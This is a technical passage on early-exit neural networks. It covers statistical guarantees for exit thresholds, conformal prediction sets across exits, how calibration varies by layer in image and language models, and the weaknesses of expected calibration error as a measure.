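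Jazbec and colleagues also apply both losses to the probabilities, using the Brier score. For one input, the score is the sum of the squared differences between the classifier's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. For the cat picture, the second classifier scores 0.23² + 0.17² + 0.06² = 0.085 and the third scores 0.003. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Limiting its increase keeps the early probabilities nearly as good as the full network's, but the full network's may be badly calibrated.

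### Four errors in a hundred

The simpler of the two guarantees takes the lowest threshold τ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

Here n is the number of calibration cases, R(τ) is their average loss at threshold τ, B is the largest possible loss on one case, and ε is the limit. The second term adds one case with loss B to stand in for the new case, whose label is unknown.

With 100 calibration cases, a largest loss of 1 and a limit of 5%, the condition becomes (S + 1)/101 ≤ 0.05, where S is the net number of extra errors. The threshold may therefore cause at most four net extra errors. For example, a threshold that makes seven correct answers wrong and corrects three wrong ones just passes. With fewer than 19 cases, a threshold that causes zero net extra errors would still fail. If no threshold passes, the network runs all its layers.

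Ordinary tuning would have allowed five errors in 100, so the guarantee requires only a slightly stricter threshold. But it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Suppose 1,000 clinics each collect 100 scans and set their own thresholds. The average of their true losses should be at most 5%, but some clinics may have a loss of 8% as long as others are below 5%.

A high-probability guarantee caps the chance that a clinic's true loss exceeds the limit, ε. At the 90% level, that chance is at most 10% for each clinic. Jazbec and colleagues obtain this guarantee by computing an upper confidence bound on the loss at each threshold. They then choose the lowest threshold for which that bound, and the bound at every higher threshold, is below ε.

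The stronger guarantee demands a much lower measured loss when data are scarce. Ringel, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control*, use an exact binomial test for losses that are either 0 or 1. It gives no credit for repaired answers, so it isn't quite the bound that Jazbec and colleagues use, but it shows the effect of sample size at a 5% limit:

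| Calibration cases | Errors allowed by ordinary tuning | By the average guarantee | By the exact test at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 49 | 40 |

### Savings on images and text

Jazbec and colleagues tested four early-exit networks on ImageNet, including MSDNet, using only 100 calibration images and repeating the test over 100 random splits of the data. With a 5% limit on lost accuracy, the networks used on average about 61% fewer layers under a guarantee that holds on average, and about 46% fewer under one that holds with high probability. The average loss on test images stayed within the limit in every setting, and the difference between the guarantees shrank with 1,000 calibration images.

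A 5% limit is loose, though, because it allows a network with 80% accuracy to fall to 75%, while the exit rules in earlier comparisons were often within a point of each other at equal computation. So the 61% is weak evidence on whether risk control makes better stopping decisions than tuning. Risk control applies a threshold to the same confidence and changes only how low that threshold can be set.

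Stopping early saves much less computation when the error limit is tighter. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes where the network labels every pixel, stopping early under the high-probability guarantee saved about 54% of layers at a 10% limit, 34% to 36% at a 5% limit, and 5% to 9% at a 1% limit. The figures cover three confidence scores (highest probability, top-two gap and entropy), each averaged over the whole image. The choice of score mattered most at the 1% limit. When that limit applied to the Brier score, no version saved any layers.

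Jazbec and colleagues repeated CALM's summarization and question-answering experiments with 100 and 1,000 calibration examples instead of the original's roughly 8,000. At the same loss limit and probability, their high-probability method saved more computation than CALM's tests, especially with 100 examples. Their method with the average guarantee saved even more, and its measured loss came close to the limit even with 100 examples.

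They recommend their method partly because it uses the assumption that a network's average performance improves with depth, which CALM's tests don't need. But both methods start their search at the highest threshold and stop at the first one that fails, so the savings probably come from a tighter bound and from crediting repaired answers. CALM's bound accepts only losses between 0 and 1, so every repair counts as 0.

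In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues fixed that weakness while keeping CALM's tests. They studied models that receive extra context, such as worked examples, which may be helpful or misleading. Their baseline is the same model's answer without the context, and the model falls back on that answer if no layer is confident enough. A loss between −1 and 1 can be converted to the required range of 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving, as long as the limit is converted the same way.

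Suppose context makes 10% of 1,000 answers worse than the baseline and 15% better. If repairs count as 0, the measured loss is 10% and the threshold fails a 5% limit. If repairs count as −1, the average loss is −0.05. Rescaling losses to run from 0 to 1 turns this into 0.475 and the limit into 0.525. The p-value is exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.05²), or about 0.007, so the threshold passes. Rescaling also halves the distance between loss and limit, so it helps only where early exits repair many answers. Wynn and colleagues report speedups of more than 50% over previous approaches across nine tasks.

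### A flaw in the average guarantee

The formula behind the average guarantee comes from conformal risk control. The original proof requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any single case. Early-exit networks break this rule whenever one exit is right about a picture and a later exit is wrong. Jazbec and colleagues offered a proof that requires this only of the average loss. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that the formula "can fail arbitrarily badly" when individual losses break the rule.

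The weaker condition turns out not to be enough. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, revisit a counterexample in which the average loss never rises with the threshold, yet the formula fails. Translated into an early-exit network, it has m early exits that each err on a random 10% of cases, independently of one another, and a last exit that is always right. Each threshold sends all cases to one exit. With 100 calibration cases and a 5% limit, an early exit passes if it makes four errors or fewer, which has a probability q of about 0.024. The formula picks the lowest threshold that passes, so the expected loss is

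0.10 × (1 − (1 − q)ᵐ).

With 20 early exits this is 3.8%, within the limit. With 100 it is 9.1%, because one of the exits will probably pass by luck. The proof by Jazbec and colleagues wrongly treats a threshold chosen using the new case as independent of that case.

The risk is much smaller in real networks. Neighboring thresholds send most inputs to the same exits, so testing 100 thresholds doesn't provide 100 independent chances of a lucky result, and the losses that Jazbec and colleagues measured stayed within the limits they set. Aldirawi and colleagues cover even the worst case by aiming for a lower limit. With 100 candidate thresholds, the limit must be lowered by 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases, or by 1.8 for 10,000. A 5% limit therefore can't be guaranteed this way with 1,000 cases, and requires a target of 3.2% with 10,000.

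The high-probability guarantee avoids the problem because it requires all higher thresholds to pass too. In the counterexample, the search would usually fail at the first early exit it tried and stop before reaching one further down that passed by chance.

### What the limit doesn't cover

Both guarantees limit only the accuracy lost by stopping early. If the full network is right 70% of the time, a limit of five percentage points allows accuracy to fall to 65%. When the calibration data is unlabeled, an early exit that repeats the full network's mistake doesn't count as an error. A hospital that needs no more than one in twenty unreviewed scans to be misclassified would have to limit that error rate directly.

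The limit also applies to the average across all cases. If a clinic's patients are 90% adults and 10% children, losses of 2% among adults and 30% among children average 4.8%, which is within a 5% limit. The clinic can calibrate on each group separately if it names the groups in advance, but it then needs enough cases from each.

New cases must also come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. A new camera, a new patient population or a retrained network voids the guarantee. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) adjusts the threshold during use without labels, but its bound relies on a learned estimate of how reliable the confidence is.

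### Limits for the cases that stop early

The average accuracy loss over all exits can be small even when the loss at the first exit is large. If 20% of images leave at the first exit and lose 20 points of accuracy, while the rest lose nothing, the average loss is only 4 points. Ringel and colleagues found this pattern in a language model that read a long passage piece by piece and stopped once it could answer a question about the passage. They set a 10% limit on the accuracy loss, to hold with 99% probability. The average loss stayed within the limit, but the loss on the questions where the model stopped soonest tended to exceed it.

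They therefore limit the loss among all cases that have stopped by time t, for every t at once. This takes a separate threshold for each time step, and the number of possible combinations is enormous, so they first search for promising combinations with a procedure that takes little compute, then test only those. On the reading task, the new rule kept the loss within 10% at every stage. They add that, without unrealistic assumptions, no useful rule can guarantee a limit on the loss at each exact stopping time or for each individual case. Their rule stops partway through the input, not partway through the layers, but the same average could hide the same problem in an early-exit network.

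*SAFE-KD* (Khazem, 2026) sets a separate threshold at each exit of an image network to limit the share of wrong answers among the images it accepts. On CIFAR-100 with a 5% limit, the observed error was 4.8%, and images used 59% of the network's depth on average. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 gave 6.8% error at 72% depth, and a fixed entropy threshold gave 7.5% error at 65% depth.

The numbers are encouraging, but the claimed guarantee has two flaws. It uses the formula for losses that never rise with the threshold, but the error rate among accepted images can rise. If an exit accepts 100 images with 5 errors, and a stricter threshold drops 10 right answers, the error rate goes from 5% to 5.6%. Khazem also calibrates each exit on all the images, including those that would have left at an earlier exit. Suppose the second exit accepts 100 images with 5 errors, but the first exit has already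 released 60 of the right ones. Only 40 images then leave at the second exit, and the error rate among them is 12.5%.

Angelopoulos has a sounder bound for a single classifier that accepts cases above a threshold. If the engineer picks the lowest threshold at which the calibration error meets the target α, the error among accepted new cases is at most

α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1).

K measures how unstable the threshold is by the largest number of places it moves in the sorted list of confidences when one case is removed. With α = 0.05, 1,000 calibration cases and an average K of 5, the bound is about 6%. K tends to be small when confidence ranks the cases well, so good ranking tightens the guarantee as well as saving computation. An early-exit network would need this bound at each exit, using only the cases that reach that exit.

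### Returning a set of labels

An exit can also return a set of labels, such as "cat or dog", with a guarantee that the set contains the right one in, say, 90% of cases. That share is called the coverage. Conformal prediction can produce such sets from any classifier by calibrating on held-out data, but the guarantee no longer holds if the sets are used to choose the exit.

Suppose a network has five exits, and each returns a single wrong label on a different tenth of the inputs and two labels, including the right one, on the rest. Each exit's output includes the right label 90% of the time, so each has 90% coverage. If the network stops at the first exit that returns a single label, it is wrong on all five tenths, and its coverage is 50%. Habib and Shihab (2026), in *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit*, measured a smaller drop on language classifiers, where coverage with separately calibrated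 exits fell to 81.4% against a target of 90%.

The remedy is to calibrate once for the whole path through the network. At each exit, a label's score is −log of its probability. For each calibration case, the engineer records the true label's highest score across all exits. With 500 cases and a 90% target, the cutoff is the 451st smallest of these scores. At any exit, the prediction set contains the labels whose highest score so far is at or below the cutoff.

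For the cat picture, with a cutoff of 1.5 and only the three intermediate classifiers:

| Classifier | Cat | Dog | Fox | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 1.11 | 2.12 | cat, dog |
| Second | 0.60 | 1.77 | 2.81 | cat |
| Third | 0.60 | 3.51 | 4.61 | cat |

A label that drops out can't return, so every earlier set contains the last set. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees that the last set contains the true label with at least 90% probability, so the set at any earlier exit does too, whatever the stopping rule. The engineer can therefore change the rule after calibration, for example to save computation when the system is busy.

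This method reached 90.1% coverage on the language tasks in 71% of the full running time. Habib and Shihab compared it with the method from *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets* (2023), whose sets also shrink with depth. That earlier method reached 91.1% coverage in 76% of the running time. A general method for choosing among prediction sets did as well as theirs. The average set had 1.41 labels. Six of the eight combinations of task and model had only two possible labels, so a set with both labels gave no answer.

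The path method's advantage is clearer with many exits and little data. On CIFAR-100, with 24 exits and only 100 calibration images, the standard correction for multiple exits returned all 100 classes, while the path method returned about three. *Active Spiking Perception* (2026), a paper on recognizing 3D objects, describes another way to avoid the correction, which is to fix the stopping rule first and then calibrate only the score at the moment of stopping.

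Neither the guarantee nor the method helps much when the early exits have too little information. Habib and Shihab also tested language models that choose the next word from a full vocabulary. The sets contained between 7,162 and 9,620 words on average, and nearly every example ran through all the layers.

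## Whether intermediate classifiers are worse calibrated than the final output

It seems natural that a classifier halfway through a network should have less reliable confidence than the final output. Whether this is true depends on how one gets a prediction out of the middle of the network. There are three common ways:

| Kind of classifier | How it is trained | What its confidence is about |
|---|---|---|
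| Trained head | on its own loss, at its own layer | its own answer |
| Borrowed head | not at all: it is the network's final output layer, applied early | its own answer or the final layer's |
| Correctness probe | afterward, on a frozen network | whether the network's answer is right |

In the best-documented image networks, trained heads are less overconfident than the final output. Borrowed heads are usually more overconfident than the final output. Correctness probes tend to be best calibrated in the middle layers.

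### Heads trained at each exit

Mofakhami and colleagues, whose lookup method translates confidence into accuracy, also measured calibration at each exit. They trained an eight-exit MSDNet on CIFAR-100 and a twelve-exit vision transformer on CIFAR-10. In each network, they trained all the exits together and weighted their losses equally.

| Layer | MSDNet accuracy | MSDNet ECE | Transformer accuracy | Transformer ECE |
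|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.08% | 0.062 | 62.14% | 0.051 |
| 2 | 66.59% | 0.083 | 72.33% | 0.143 |
| 3 | 69.24% | 0.089 | 75.76% | 0.191 |
| 4 | 71.67% | 0.091 | 77.79% | 0.231 |
| 5 | 73.01% | 0.107 | 78.29% | 0.254 |
| 6 | 74.17% | 0.102 | 78.37% | 0.269 |
| 7 | 74.68% | 0.119 | 78.77% | 0.277 |
| 8 | 74.92% | 0.139 | 78.94% | 0.282 |
| 9 | | | 79.06% | 0.282 |
| 10 | | | 79.10% | 0.286 |
| 11 | | | 79.15% | 0.294 |
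| 12 | | | 79.25% | 0.299 |

In both networks, the first exit has the lowest ECE and the last has the highest. Mofakhami and colleagues describe the miscalibration as overconfidence that grows with depth. After layer 5, the transformer gains less than one point of accuracy while its ECE keeps rising, so the later layers increase confidence more than accuracy.

The transformer's ECE values are too high to take literally. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the ECE of a purely overconfident classifier can't exceed its error rate. Yet the transformer's ECE exceeds its error rate from layer 4 onward, and at the last layer the two are 0.299 and 0.208. Averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy without weighting each confidence group by its size could produce such numbers. The increase in ECE with depth is more trustworthy than the values themselves, because the reliability diagrams also show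 overconfidence growing with depth.

ECE also rises in a smaller MSDNet with four exits, from 0.093 to 0.117. Its last exit classifies 71.4% of images correctly, nearly the same accuracy as the fourth exit of the larger network (71.7%), which has an ECE of 0.091. The middle exit was therefore better calibrated than the final exit of similar accuracy. This comparison covers only one pair of networks, but one would expect the opposite result if being in the middle of a network itself harmed calibration.

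An underconfident layer can still make some confident mistakes, so the snake photograph that a transformer misclassified with high confidence at layer 5 is consistent with this pattern. That was a different transformer, pretrained on a much larger collection of images, but it also grew more confident with depth. Its early layers were underconfident, and it became overconfident only past layer 9.

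### The final output layer, applied early

Most language models have no intermediate classifiers. Researchers can still get early predictions by applying the model's own output layer to an earlier layer's internal state, a technique called the logit lens. The raw scores at layer ℓ are

z_ℓ = W × norm(h_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the state at that layer, norm is the model's last normalization step, and W is the matrix that turns a state into one score per word. This requires no training, but W was fitted to the states of the last layer, and earlier states can look quite different.

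Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, measured the effect on a recursive language model, which runs the same layers several times. Their model has 543 million parameters and two blocks of layers that each run four times, for eight runs in total. They stopped it after one, two or four runs, applied the output layer, and fitted a temperature on held-out text.

The fitted temperature was between 1.38 and 1.63 at every truncated depth and about 1.00 at full depth, both on mathematical and other text and in several versions of the model. A fitted temperature above 1 indicates overconfidence. For the cat picture, a temperature of 1.47 would lower the confidence from 0.96 to 0.88.

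The overconfidence was about as large after four runs as after one, and it vanished only at the depth where the output layer had been trained. If too little computation had caused it, it should have shrunk gradually with each run. But the second block starts only after the fourth run, so that block could have caused the drop.

To test the role of training, Dau and colleagues trained the model for another 1,000 steps in three different ways:

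| Further training | Temperature after one run | After all eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 1.02 |
| Always eight runs | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| Each block runs a varying number of times | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| The model stops after one to eight runs in total | 1.07 | 1.03 |

The third version varied the depth but didn't help. It always used both blocks, so the output layer never trained on a state that came from the first block alone, which is what it receives when the model stops after one, two or four runs. The fourth version trained on those cases and was close to calibrated at every depth, but it predicted worse at full depth, where the loss per word rose from 1.44 to 1.58.

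They then trained three models of the same design from scratch. After 6,000 steps, the difference between the highest and lowest fitted temperatures was 0.37 in the model that always used eight runs, 0.01 in the one that used between one and eight, and 0.21 in the one that used between five and eight. Varying the depth during training therefore helps only if it covers the depths at which the model will stop. In the model that always used eight runs, the difference grew from 0.10 after 1,500 steps to 0.37 after 6,000, so the output layer became more specialized as training went on.

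Huginn, another team's recursive model with about 3.5 billion parameters, fits this explanation. Its developers varied the number of runs during training, and its fitted temperature stays between 0.94 and 0.99 whether it makes one run or 32.

Ordinary language models show the same overconfidence, but their main problem when they stop early is that their predictions are poor. On general text, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 28-layer model, needed a temperature of 1.91 after four layers and 1.03 at the end. On mathematical text, the full model's loss per word was 0.90. After half the layers it was 9.44, and the best temperature lowered that only to 9.40, so the model's early predictions would be useless even if they were calibrated. In the recursive model, by contrast, refitting the temperature closed about a quarter of the gap in loss between one run and eight.

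### A late correction

In ordinary language models, overconfidence can build up and then shrink in the last few layers. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, described this late correction on multiple-choice questions. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, then found it in all three language models they used to label news articles as real or fake, on all three sets of articles.

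The models had to answer A or B. Accuracy in the early and middle layers was near zero, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the most likely next word at those layers was often an ordinary word and not a letter. The answer emerged at around layer 22 of 32. Confidence then rose above accuracy, and the final layers brought it back down. At the final layer, Llama-3-8B had an ECE of 0.016 on a set where it was 87% accurate, but 0.173 on a harder set where it was 60% accurate.

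This pattern complicates early exits because the correction comes after the layers where the answer has just formed, which look like a good place to stop.

Joshi and colleagues point to earlier research that links final calibration to "entropy neurons" in the last layer. These neurons add to the state in directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero. The addition hardly affects the scores directly, but it makes the state larger, so the normalization step shrinks the rest of the state. This moves all the scores closer together, much as a higher temperature would. A model that stops before the last layer misses this adjustment.

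### When a middle layer beats the last one

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, found an exception to the pattern. They tested eight families of language models in more than 100 languages. In English, Llama 3's calibration improved with depth and was best at the last layer. In most other languages, it was best at a late-middle layer, about layer 24 of 32 or later, and then got worse. They suggest that the last layers specialize in English output, while the middle layers' representation of meaning depends less on the language.

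The team also used these layers to improve the confidence estimates. The table shows results for Llama 3 and Aya, a model built for many languages, on a multiple-choice exam in 15 languages. The Brier score here is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

| Source of the confidence | Llama 3: ECE | Brier | AUROC | Aya: ECE | Brier | AUROC |
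|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.64 | 0.244 | 0.305 | 0.68 |
| Best single layer | 0.143 | 0.228 | 0.71 | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.67 |
| Average of all layers with better ECE than the last | 0.118 | 0.202 | 0.74 | 0.131 | 0.238 | 0.69 |
| The same, with layers chosen for each language | 0.060 | 0.205 | 0.73 | 0.114 | 0.227 | 0.68 |

Zhou and colleagues always take the answer from the final layer, so these figures don't show that the model could have stopped at a middle layer. They measure a middle layer's confidence as the probability it gives to the final answer, and they score that confidence by whether the final answer is right. Suppose the final answer is B, but a middle layer gives B a probability of 0.3 and C a probability of 0.6. They would record a confidence of 0.3 in B, whereas a network that stopped at that layer would answer C with a confidence of 0.6.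 The method can therefore help decide whether to pass a finished answer to a person, but every layer still has to run.

The fall in ECE may also exaggerate the improvement. For another model, Mistral, the study reports 0.1% accuracy in Bengali, an ECE of 0.497 and a Brier score of 0.117. With almost no right answers, that ECE implies an average confidence of about 0.5, which would make the Brier score at least 0.247. An ECE calculation that ignores the sizes of the confidence groups could explain this mismatch too. The Brier score and AUROC don't use groups, and they improved less consistently. Llama 3's best single layer had a much better AUROC than the last layer but barely improved the Brier score. Averaging several layers improved both. In Aya, the Brier score improved but AUROC hardly changed.

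The most dramatic result was on Bengali mathematics problems, where Llama 3's expected calibration error was 0.66 at the last layer and 0.016 at layer 23. But the researchers picked layer 23 in hindsight. Llama 3 solved 18% of the problems, so a layer that gave every answer a confidence of 0.18 would have done just as well without separating right answers from wrong ones.

In a fairer test, one layer was chosen for all languages using validation data and then evaluated on new problems. Average ECE for languages other than English fell from 0.384 to 0.251 on mathematics, but only from 0.257 to 0.240 on open-ended factual questions. Calibration in English got worse on both.

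A variant called the tuned lens adds a small trained translation step for each layer, so that the layer's state better suits the model's final output head. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* applied it to five models and 12 datasets. The probability of the final answer changed across the layers in much the same way for certain and uncertain outputs. How quickly an answer forms may therefore reveal little about how uncertain it is.

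### Probes before and after an answer

A correctness probe doesn't answer the question itself. It estimates the chance that the model's answer is right. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on five open language models, using questions about facts, logic and mathematics. One set of probes used the model's internal state before it had answered, and the other used its state afterward. Each probe was a logistic regression,

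p(right) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the state at one layer, w and b are fitted numbers, and σ converts the result to a probability. The table gives the probes' ECE for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers:

| Layer | Facts: before, after | Logic: before, after | Mathematics: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.21, 0.14 | 0.29, 0.24 | 0.39, 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.16, 0.09 | 0.24, 0.19 | 0.33, 0.22 |
| 24 | 0.18, 0.10 | 0.33, 0.20 | 0.38, 0.23 |
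| 32 | 0.19, 0.18 | 0.39, 0.28 | 0.44, 0.25 |

Layer 16 was the best calibrated in every column. It also ranked answers better than the last layer, layer 32, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.66 respectively for facts after answering.

Kale concludes that calibration is usually best around layers 16 to 24 and often gets worse in the final layers. The evidence for a late decline is weaker than this suggests, because the tables stop at layer 32, which is the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B but only halfway through the 64 layers of Qwen3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, layer 32 was about as well calibrated as layer 16 on factual questions.

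In Llama, the probes were better calibrated after the answer than before it at every layer tested, and the same was true in most comparisons in the other models. Averaged over the five models, ECE on factual questions was 0.161 before the answer and 0.104 after it. Waiting for the answer takes about 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation, so Kale also trained a predictor to estimate the later probe's output from the earlier state, which had an ECE of 0.133. With only 25 training examples, this predictor beat an ordinary early probe, but the comparison is uneven because the later probe it learned from had used the full training set.

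More computation doesn't always improve calibration. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that in models that reason in writing, ECE rose with each step when confidence came from word probabilities. Average confidence stayed nearly constant while accuracy varied. The study had no labels for individual steps, so it scored every step by whether the final answer was right. Its ECE values for early steps therefore measure how well confidence predicts whether the final answer will be right.

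On facts and logic, the probes' ECE was 0.17 to 0.20 lower than that of the confidence the models stated in words. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, since they had trained on labeled answers and the stated confidence was uncorrected. But *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also suggests that useful information is present before the model expresses it. Training a model to state calibrated confidence appeared to change mainly how the late layers turn an existing signal into words.

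A middle-layer probe is therefore a reasonable basis for deferring. A system can use it to send a question to a larger model before the first model starts generating an answer. The probe can't replace an exit, because it doesn't produce an answer.

### What causes the differences

An early classifier might be miscalibrated because it had no training at its depth, because it overfitted, or because it has too little capacity. A short calculation helps tell these apart. Suppose one multiplies all the raw scores z by a number β, which is the same as using a temperature of 1/β. The cross-entropy loss on a case with true class y is then

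L(β) = −βz_y + log Σₖ exp(βzₖ),

and its slope at β = 1 is

Σₖ pₖzₖ − z_y.

Training can already scale the scores by changing the size of the output weights. Once training has converged, the average slope over the training data should therefore be close to zero, so the best temperature on those data is about 1. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a more general link between loss and calibration to explain why language models are often calibrated after ordinary training on text. The same theory predicts that reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning can break this calibration.

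The three causes should leave different traces:

| Cause | Best temperature on training data | On new data | What should fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training at that depth | can be far from 1 | similar | training at that depth |
| Overfitting | about 1 | above 1 | more data or a simpler classifier |
| Limited capacity | about 1 | about 1 | little to fix in calibration, but a larger classifier may be more accurate |

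The best-supported explanation for overconfidence in borrowed heads is a lack of training at the depths where they are used. Dau and colleagues changed only which depths were used in training, and the overconfidence disappeared at the depths they included.

The last exit of the MSDNet is the most overconfident, probably because of the kind of overfitting that Guo and colleagues described. An early exit has less capacity to fit the training images, which lowers its accuracy but may protect its calibration. Kale also found worse calibration in probes with more capacity. On factual questions after the answer, a logistic regression trained on 600 examples had an ECE of 0.104, compared with 0.331 for a probe with one hidden layer and 0.392 for one with two. Kale attributes the higher errors to overfitting.

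The direct test would fit a temperature at every exit twice, once on training data and once on new data. Mofakhami and colleagues fitted temperatures only on validation data, and Dau and colleagues only on held-out text. A second experiment would attach a trained head and a borrowed head to the same layer of a frozen model and score each on its own answers. If only the borrowed head were overconfident, the layer's features couldn't be the cause.

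None of the three causes explains why the early layers of the ImageNet transformer are underconfident. Altered training images may be the reason. Engineers often crop, distort or blend training images, which makes them harder to classify than the test images, and a classifier calibrated on the harder images would be underconfident on the easier ones. If this explanation is right, the best temperature would be about 1 on the altered training images and below 1 on the same images unaltered.

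## What an average calibration score leaves out

Most of these comparisons between layers rely on expected calibration error (ECE), which averages over every case a classifier labels. A stopping rule acts only on cases where the classifier's confidence is above a threshold, and that confidence can be badly wrong even when the ECE is very low.

Suppose an intermediate classifier labels 1,000 pictures with these results:

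| Confidence | Pictures | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 0.60 | 300 | 180 | 60% |

Only the first row is miscalibrated. Its gap of 0.09 affects a tenth of the pictures, so

ECE = 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.009.

That calibration error is lower than the 0.0126 Guo and colleagues got by applying temperature scaling to their ResNet. But with a threshold of 0.97, only the pictures in the first row exit, and one in ten of those answers is wrong, although the confidence implies one in a hundred.

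If a share s of the cases exit and ECE is e, the gap between confidence and accuracy among those cases can be as large as e/s, as long as no confidence group straddles the threshold. With an ECE of 0.02, the gap is at most 0.025 if 80% of cases exit, but it can reach 0.4 if only 5% do. A low ECE is therefore least informative about strict thresholds, which people choose when mistakes are serious.

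Later exits also receive mostly the harder pictures, because earlier exits have already removed the easy ones. A classifier calibrated on all pictures can be overconfident on those that remain, which was one of the flaws in Khazem's guarantee. A later exit's ECE should be computed only on the pictures that reach it.

### Equal confidence, unequal chances

A threshold can also mislead when the exits are calibrated as a group. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. But everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, and only 20% of people in the other half.

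Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure the cost of such differences with the grouping loss, one of three parts of the average Brier score:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The calibration loss is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the actual rate among people given that risk. The grouping loss is the average squared difference between that rate and each person's true risk. The irreducible loss comes from randomness that no classifier could predict. For the people at 0.6, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16, and the irreducible loss is (0 + 0.2 × 0.8)/2 = 0.08. Two-thirds of the total loss of 0.24 is therefore avoidable, even though ECE is zero. Recalibration can't remove the grouping loss, because it gives everyone at 0.6 the same new number.

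True risks are unknown, so the team estimates a lower bound. They take cases with similar confidence and use a decision tree, fitted to the network's internal features, to split them into regions with different accuracy. They then measure how much accuracy varies between regions on fresh cases and subtract the variation that chance and the width of the confidence groups would produce.

The team applied this method to 15 image networks trained on ImageNet. Most had a substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. After recalibration, ConvNeXt's confidence matched its accuracy on average, but it was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the team found little or no grouping loss. A language model that sorted questions by topic likewise had a grouping loss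 on topics absent from its training but showed no sign of one on familiar topics.

The problem is therefore well documented for unusual inputs and much less so for ordinary ones, though a lower bound near zero doesn't rule it out. The classifiers tested were also all final ones. The evidence for intermediate exits on ordinary pictures is indirect. Kubaty and colleagues trained a small network to predict correctness, and it chose exits better than calibrated confidence did, so pictures with the same confidence evidently differed in their chance of being classified correctly.

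### Too few bins, too few cases

ECE is also hard to measure, because errors within a confidence group can cancel. Suppose a group covers confidences from 0.9 to 1.0. Half of its cases have a confidence of 0.92 and are all classified correctly, and the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and are classified correctly 90% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the group adds nothing to ECE, although the confidence is off by 0.08 in both halves. A threshold of 0.97 releases only the second half, where the error rate is 10%, five times the 2% implied by the confidence.

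In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that grouping predictions can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it, given unlimited data. For any choice of groups, they could construct an example where the measured error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also saw this effect when they recalibrated an ImageNet network and measured its calibration on 25,000 pictures. The measured error was about 0.02 with the usual 15 groups, but by using finer groups they found that the true error was at least twice as large.

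Small samples instead make ECE too high, because it counts chance deviations as errors. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has 20 cases at confidence 0.9, their accuracy will differ from 0.9 by about 0.05 on average. On 1,000 pictures, a perfectly calibrated classifier with the confidences in the first table would have an average ECE of about 0.016 from chance alone. That is higher than the 0.009 of the classifier whose most confident answers were wrong ten times as often as their confidence implied.

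Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated classifiers with known calibration errors and found that the bias in estimated error was worst for perfectly calibrated ones. Reliably detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. They recommend groups that contain equal numbers of cases instead of covering equal ranges of confidence, because image networks tend to put most pictures in the top group. The choice of measure can also change which recalibration method looks best. Choosing by standard ECE led to the same method as a more careful estimate for only three of ten networks, compared with seven for their own measure.

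Kumar and colleagues recommend an older correction from weather forecasting, which subtracts the expected contribution of chance from each group's squared gap:

(confidence − accuracy)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of cases in the group. If 18 of 20 cases at confidence 0.95 are right, the squared gap is 0.0025 and the correction is 0.0047. Subtracting the correction from the squared gap gives a negative number, so these 20 cases provide no evidence of miscalibration.

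Kubaty and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce ECE from 0.21 to 0.02. That drop is far too large to be a measurement artifact, but differences of 0.01 between neighboring exits may well be artifacts.

### Confidently wrong at the fourth layer

*Beyond Greedy Exits* gives an example of confident early mistakes. Bajpai and Hanawal attached classifiers to BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, and tested it on QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In the first three layers, most probabilities stayed around 0.5. At the fourth layer, the classifier gave the wrong answer a probability above 0.7 in about 12% of cases.

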